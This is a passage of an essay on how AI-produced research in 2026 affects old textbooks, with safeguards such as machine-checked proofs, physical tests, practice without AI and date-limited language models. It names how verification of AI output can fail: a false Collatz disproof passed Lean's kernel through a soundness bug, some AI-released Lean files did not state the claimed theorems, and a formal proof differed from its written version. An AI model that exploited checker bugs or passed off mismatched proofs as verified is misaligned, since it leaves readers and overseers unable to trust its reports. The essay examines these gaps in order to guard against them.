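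A document that needs updating may still be correct. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* looked at reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, an organisation that produces them for doctors. Reviewers had updated 293 of the 682 reviews by June 2017, and 204 of those combined trial results on a main outcome. Only 8 of the 204, or 4 percent, changed their conclusion. Many of the updates had no new trials to add, which lowers the rate. But even if all eight changes came from the 60 reviews whose main analysis gained new trials, the rate among those 60 would be 13 percent. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier figures of 3 to 9 percent for updated Cochrane reviews.

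Similarly, of the 25 recommendations in the Spanish guidelines that needed updating, new evidence changed the direction of only one, on drug treatment for depression. So even when 92 percent of a collection needs updating after 20 years, most of its conclusions may still be right. But a learner can't tell from the old text which ones have changed.

### What AI-driven research changes

All of these rates come from a time when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now produce some of it much faster. A well-documented example comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers have long tried to reduce the number of steps a computer needs to multiply two square tables of numbers. For tables with *n* rows, the school method takes about *n*³ steps, and better methods have a smaller exponent. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity,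 a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, lists the records. An exponent of about 2.376, from 1990, stood for twenty years, while Google DeepMind's record of 2.371177, from August 2026, stood for about two months.

OpenAI then reduced the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.25 in October. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a proof that it can go no lower followed in November. Gasarch had expected either another improvement or a long wait, and had not considered that somebody might prove 2.25 optimal. Any textbook that gives the best known exponent is now out of date, but the school method and Volker Strassen's faster 1969 method, which students usually learn next, still work.

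Also in October 2026, AI overturned two assumptions that older algorithms texts treat as standard. Both concern how quickly a problem can be solved. The textbook method for 3SUM, which is deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The textbook method for all-pairs shortest paths, which is finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. After decades of failed attempts, most researchers assumed that nobody could reduce either exponent at all.

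Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered and they simplified and strengthened. The exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a 3SUM list of a million numbers, the new algorithm is only about 1 percent faster, even if each step takes no longer than before. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. A programmer who learned the textbook method in 2015 has no practical reason to stop using it.

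Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints an explanation from about two years earlier because it had gone out of date. The old definitions and textbook running times are still right, as is the statement that 15 to 20 other problems are tied to 3SUM, so that either all of them have faster algorithms or none does. Only the belief that none does has turned out to be wrong. The old explanation also acknowledged that the grounds for this belief were weak, because many people's failure to find faster algorithms was not mathematical evidence.

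Alman and Vassilevska Williams make a similar point about the links between problems. Researchers had mostly used these links to argue that a problem was hard. Now they can also use them to apply the new method to many other problems and solve those faster. The links a student learned from an old book are still valid, although the book used them as evidence that the problems were hard.

Some old theorems are still valid but no longer useful. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, and the exponential-time hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in late October 2026. Researchers had proved many theorems showing that a particular problem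 is hard if the hypothesis is true. Because it is false, those theorems no longer show that anything is hard. The new algorithm is still far too slow to count as efficient, so the introductory chapter on hard problems needs little change.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made some old books on number theory more useful in one respect. For more than a century, mathematicians proved theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, so those theorems now hold without the "if".

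djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. At the earlier pace, it would have taken more than 60 years to resolve half of such a list. At the recent pace it would take less than one, though the pace may not hold if AI has solved the more tractable problems first. A chapter on open problems could once serve a whole career, but students now have to check it before they rely on it.

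Most of these results add to old books without contradicting them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI released on one day in October and classed 78 of them (21 percent) as counterexamples, which show that a proposed general statement is false. Some of the others also disproved something. But the disproved claims in old books were normally conjectures, and careful writers had called them that.

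None of this changes much for a beginner. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some to lead to practical advances once people understood the ideas. Hardly anyone understood them when he wrote. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, could not read its AI-written proof without help from an AI. For people who distrust AI, needing it to read such proofs is a bigger obstacle than the age of their books.

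More readable versions of a result can follow quickly. Within days of the disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs intended to be simple. A simpler account of the 3SUM result appeared the same month as the original.

Practical fields may be more exposed than mathematics. If AI doubled the pace of medical research, the median time before a systematic review goes out of date might fall from 5.5 years to 2.75, and the share still current after ten years would drop from 28 percent to 8 percent. But medicine may not speed up nearly that much, because trials on patients take time however fast an AI proposes treatments. The basic chemistry an operator uses would hardly change in either case.

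### Old code and AI-written systems

By 2045, an AI may also have rewritten the program that runs the town's water plant. Nobody seems to have measured how useful code from 2020 is for understanding such systems, but it probably depends on what the AI kept from the old program.

Old material will help a good deal if the AI kept the standard languages and protocols. Many plants program their controllers in ladder logic, which looks like a wiring diagram and has been part of an international standard since 1993. Their devices often communicate through Modbus, a protocol from 1979. A trainee could learn both from old manuals and then read the AI's program line by line. She still wouldn't know why the AI had arranged it that way, and she couldn't read all of a program with a million lines.

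Old material would help much less if the AI had invented its own programming language, or if it controlled the valves directly without a program people could read. She might then understand the pumps and sensors but not the decisions that link them. A town could avoid this by requiring its AI to write control software only in languages the archive documents.

The plant's own program from 2020 could be more valuable than any public code. If it still runs, the trainee can feed it a year of recorded sensor readings and compare its commands with those the new program gave. Wherever they differ, the AI has either improved something or made a mistake, so she knows which commands to check. The comparison becomes harder as the town replaces equipment, because the old program has no instructions for a pump installed in 2038.

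### Old books as a first step

A beginner can start with the material that goes out of date most slowly. The trainee's first year would mostly cover arithmetic, basic chemistry, how water flows in pipes and how to read a diagram. She can learn nearly all of that from books printed before 2022, and it prepares her to follow newer work.

A recent discovery can owe much to old publications. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) cites nine works, six of them from before November 2022. Two of these, from 1981 and 1982, contain the matrix multiplication methods on which the new algorithm builds. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed. A student with a pre-AI archive could read most of what the discovery relies on.

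People can also use old methods to test new ones. A student can write the textbook 3SUM method in about ten lines and run it on thousands of random lists of 1,000 numbers. If she gets a faster program that she can't understand, she can run it on the same lists and compare the answers. This test would soon catch a program that is often wrong, but it could miss a rare fault.

The trainee could approach the PFAS limits the same way. Older textbooks explain how activated carbon traps chemicals on its surface and why it eventually stops working. With that knowledge, she can follow newer guidance on removing PFAS with carbon. She can then have a laboratory test the water before and after the filter to see whether the filter works.

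Old books get some of the basics wrong. Biology students, for example, were once taught that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. Starting with old books is risky because people tend to hold on to what they learned first. The risk is greater in medicine than in mathematics, so a student nurse should probably learn anatomy from the archive and leave treatments for later. A water-treatment trainee can learn from a 2010 textbook why chlorine needs time to kill germs, but she has to check the current rules before she sets a dose for the town.

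## What else would people need besides old documents?

The old books available to the water-plant trainee contain nothing people learned after 2022, omit know-how that nobody wrote down, and include some outdated advice. Other safeguards could partly fill these gaps, but people developed most of them for other purposes, such as checking mathematics or selling novels, and using them to relearn a skill from a distrusted AI would be new.

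### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics and parts of software, people can check a new claim without trusting whoever made it. The author writes the proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a fairly small program called a kernel checks each step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author could write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and use the rule that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). If an AI wrote 2*ab* on the right side instead, the kernel would reject the proof, however persuasive the AI's explanation was.

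Software has checked even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released as 17 million lines of Lean, the formal language most popular with mathematicians. The Lean community certified it the next day, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two tools confirmed that it proves exactly the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's shared library. Several kernels, written independently in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted that version too, in a run of about five hours.

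Mathematicians can now rely on the Riemann Hypothesis, but hardly anyone understands why it is true. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still depended on thirteen claims that it didn't fully prove. A student can use the theorem in further work without learning any number theory from it.

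The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the faulty version. A true statement weaker than the intended one is more dangerous. Of 290 sets of Lean code that OpenAI released with its October papers, about 38 don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed they did, but a hurried reader could easily assume it.

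A written explanation can differ from the formal proof in the same way. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. A student who reads the written proof is studying an argument that Lean's kernel never checked, although the mismatch doesn't make the Lean proof wrong.

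The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof exploited a missing check. It also got past an out-of-date copy of an independent kernel through an unrelated bug. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help because a false proof has to exploit a different bug in each. Lawrence Paulson is more sceptical. He writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed.

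Lean now also comes with a kernel called con-leche, which has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is sound. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy human supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). People who distrust AI may not find that very reassuring, though Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Breitner, who supervised the work, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless somebody asked it to (2026, *Riemann con leche*). A cautious town could archive a human-written kernel from before the cut-off date, but it would also need a newer one, because people may later have found bugs in the old one.

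People can prove that a computer program behaves a certain way on every input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs built from the libraries won't crash when they start from 239 specified points, receive less than 64 megabytes of input and run on a modelled computer. They don't show that the programs give useful answers.

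The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that, as part of the project, Claude also proved that the Linux code for a common compression format follows RFC 1950, the format's official specification, which people wrote in 1996. A pre-AI archive can therefore supply the standard that new, AI-written code has to meet.

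The town could ask for a proof that its plant's control program never orders more than 5 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Someone would still have to choose that limit and think of what the statement leaves out, such as whether the dosing pump stops when the water stops flowing. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the company's human labour went into getting the statements and definitions right, over dozens of rounds of review, though this was still much easier than checking every argument by hand. Even a perfect statement would cover only the program's commands, not physical faults such as a stuck valve.

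AI has greatly reduced the work of writing formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years. Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), it worked from an account that three mathematicians wrote in 1995. Hales adds that a group at Meta has formalised large parts of 26 textbooks. An archive's mathematics books could be formalised too, which would expose honest mistakes in them. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that a rushed effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

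Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking the Fermat proof, and he finished on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People who distrust an AI would want a computer from someone other than its maker.

### Physical tests

A proof checker cannot prove that chlorine kills a particular germ, because that is a fact about the world. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare proof checking, which takes seconds, with the search for new battery materials. There, a simulation takes hours and gives only an indirect sign of whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result.

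Many lessons at a water plant are quick to test. If the AI teaches that the river water uses up 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre in half an hour, the trainee can dose a beaker, wait, and use a colour-change kit to measure the chlorine left. She can try a new washing routine on one filter while the others keep running. Tests can also cover equipment too new for the archive. To check whether a sensor first sold in 2031 reads too low in winter, she can mix a solution of known strength, chill half of it and compare the readings.

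Other mistakes take much longer to show. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, switched to river water and didn't add a chemical that keeps pipes from corroding. Residents soon complained about the colour and smell, but doctors didn't show until September 2015 that more children had high levels of lead in their blood. An AI that taught operators to leave the chemical out would pass every jar test. The trainee could soak old pipe in treated water for several months and measure the lead, but she would have no reason to unless she already suspected the pipes. An old handbook with a chapter on corrosion would give her that reason.

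Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the AI recommends a safety valve that sticks once in every 1,000 operations, the trainee would have to operate it about 3,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it stick. She therefore needs accident reports and long records from other plants to learn about rare or delayed failures.

She also needs instruments she can trust, and some may contain AI software by 2045. She can check a modern meter with reference solutions, which old laboratory manuals explain how to make from weighed chemicals.

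Failed tests are worth recording. Bisht and colleagues point out that published research leaves out most failures, along with the laboratory's tacit knowledge. They cite a 2016 study in which a computer model trained on unpublished failed experiments beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. A log of doses that didn't work would give the next trainee some of the know-how that manuals omit.

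### Regular practice without AI

The surest way to preserve unwritten know-how is to keep using it. Park and colleagues, whose equations gave the recovery times, also simulated a rule requiring people to do a fixed share of their work without AI. The simulated AI performed at 90 percent of expert level.

| Share of work done without AI | Capability kept (full = 100%) |
|---|---|
| No rule | 16% |
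| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 40% | 53% |

In a simulation by Park and colleagues, doing 20 percent of tasks without AI raised the share of full capability that people kept from 16 to 31 percent. This is the "92% more" in their abstract, but it falls short of the majority they write that the rule preserves. To keep half, people need to do about 40 percent of the work themselves. A better AI would probably make things worse. With no rule and an AI at 95 percent of expert level, simulated capability fell to under 5 percent. Nobody has tested these figures on real workers.

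Accidental practice also helped. When the simulated AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, people kept 35 percent of their capability, compared with 13 percent when it never failed. Park and colleagues therefore suggest planned "fire drills". Aviation has a partial precedent, since the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is light.

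Park and colleagues estimate that people produce about 20 percent less on practice days. One such day in a five-day week would reduce weekly output by 4 percent. The 20 percent estimate looks low for work that AI mostly does. If people got only half as much done without AI, one practice day a week would reduce output by 10 percent.

Practice also has to be safe for patients and customers. In a hospital, radiologists could read a fifth of the films before seeing the AI's opinion, then compare the two readings. The patient still gets both, and the hospital gets a record of where they differ. At the water plant, an operator could set the dose from her own jar test, with the AI intervening only if the dose is dangerous.

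Trainees could also reproduce known results by hand. Laboratories that test American drinking water already do something similar when they analyse samples whose contents only the supplier knows. The trainee could take the river readings from a day in 2015, work out the dose herself and look up what the operators used. She could then check her answer against the work of people who knew the job, without asking the AI. This works only for problems somebody has already solved, and only if the plant kept its records.

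### New books by human writers

Experts could keep an archive current by adding to it, but readers would need some way to know that people wrote the new material. The best-known attempt is the Authors Guild's certificate, which relies on the author's signed agreement. According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, authors must also verify their identity, and the text may contain no more than a trivial amount of AI writing. The Guild limits how many titles an author can register in a year, publishes a searchable list and threatens to sue cheats for trademark infringement. It doesn't examine the book because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, though newer detectors have weakened that argument, at least for unedited prose.

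The scheme is free for members and costs everyone else $10 a title, but it is small. Lit Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books are AI free* reports that over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026. Amazon releases about 5,000 new ebooks in half a day. The scheme also covers only books so far, which excludes the service bulletins and online manuals a repairer would want.

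For relearning, a bigger weakness is that the certificate covers the wording and not the facts. An engineer could learn everything she knows about a new pump from an AI, write a manual entirely in her own words and honestly sign the agreement. Any false rule the AI had taught her would then appear in a book certified as human. A certificate for technical books would need to record whether the author's knowledge came from her own measurements, a manufacturer's drawings, an AI's explanation or some other source, so that readers could weigh the book accordingly.

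Archivists could keep certified books separate from the pre-2022 collection and timestamp each one on arrival. If an author later turned out to have lied, the old collection would be unaffected. Archivists would need to check whether a new edition has its own certificate, because the Guild requires a new one when an author adds or revises a lot of text.

### Language models trained only on old text

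Some developers have trained language models only on text from before a chosen year. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one trained on text from before 1931, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They want to study how well such a model can predict later events or arrive at later inventions. Hobbyists can afford to build small models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* spending about $80 on one with 340 million parameters and a cut-off of 1900.

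In an early test of how well talkie predicts the future, Levine and colleagues gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. They measured how many bits the model needed to encode each byte of a description, a number that rises when the words are harder to predict. Descriptions of events after 1930 were harder to predict, especially those of events in the 1950s and 1960s. The same measurement could help reveal later text that had leaked into the training data, because descriptions of events covered in that text should be easier to predict. But an average can't rule out that the training data included a particular later document.

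*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used historical events to test for leaks and found signs of later knowledge despite extensive filtering. It traced some of that knowledge to periodicals. The filter went by each source's main date, so a 1950 volume of a journal founded in 1890 could get through. An archivist who relied on catalogue dates could make the same mistake and admit a 2025 issue of a journal founded in 1990. Later social attitudes may also leak in, and these are harder to detect than a mention of a war.

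Training usually has a second stage, in which example conversations teach the model to follow instructions. Those examples can also contain knowledge from after the old documents were written, particularly if a modern AI wrote them. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) says a fair test requires evaluation text that is statistically independent of the text used in both stages. Its models have cut-offs in the internet era and learned from old web snapshots, news and scientific papers.

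An easier option is to tell a modern AI to ignore everything after a given date. *TEMPO* (Zhang, 2026) found that instructions alone don't work reliably, and that special training cut leakage of later information from 2–13 percent to 0.6–3.7 percent. This doesn't help people who distrust the AI, because the same system still determines what they are told.

Dated models would make poor teachers because they can invent facts, like any language model, and they repeat the errors and prejudices of their sources. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports that Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical distortions in talkie, including racism and sexism.

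Language models could be more useful for search, where the reader goes on to open the document herself. A trainee who types "cloudy" needs a program that also finds pages on "turbidity". She may not need a new model for this, because Google's BERT dates from 2018 and the much larger BLOOM from July 2022. The archive could include copies of their files with a proven date. An old model could still rank the right page too low, so she should also run a keyword search.

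Modern models can do much more with a large collection. Active History's *Can You Read Two Million Pages?* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes turning 20,000 early modern documents into an index of 218,000 entities, such as people and places, and 692,000 links between them. Models from before 2022 followed instructions much less reliably, so they would probably make a worse index.

### How the safeguards compare

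| Safeguard | Main cost | What people must trust | Can it start once the experts are gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI archive | Selecting, licensing and dating the items | Provenance, and the original writers | Partly, if copies survive |
| Machine-checked proof | Large computers and careful review of statements | The kernel, and whoever approved the statement | Yes, but few people could judge the statement |
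| Physical tests | Minutes for a beaker, years for a pipe | The instruments, and the choice of what to measure | Yes, where a mistake is harmless |
| Regular practice | Slower work on practice days | The practitioners' own skill | No, people would first have to relearn the skill |
| Certified new books | The expert's time, and up to $10 a title | The author's honesty and sources | No, except for what people have relearned |
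| Dated language models | About $80 for a tiny one, far more for a capable one | The dates of the training text, and the developer | Yes, if enough old text survives |

Proof checking requires the least trust, but it covers only a small part of most trades. Physical tests cover more of the water plant's work and are the best check on new equipment, though they reveal little about slow or rare dangers. Dated models add the least, because a good reading list solves much of the same problem and anyone can inspect the list.

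Delay does the most harm to practice and new books, because both need people who can already do the job. The town can buy test kits and computers in any year, so it should start with practice days for its operators and pay them to write down what they know while they still work there.
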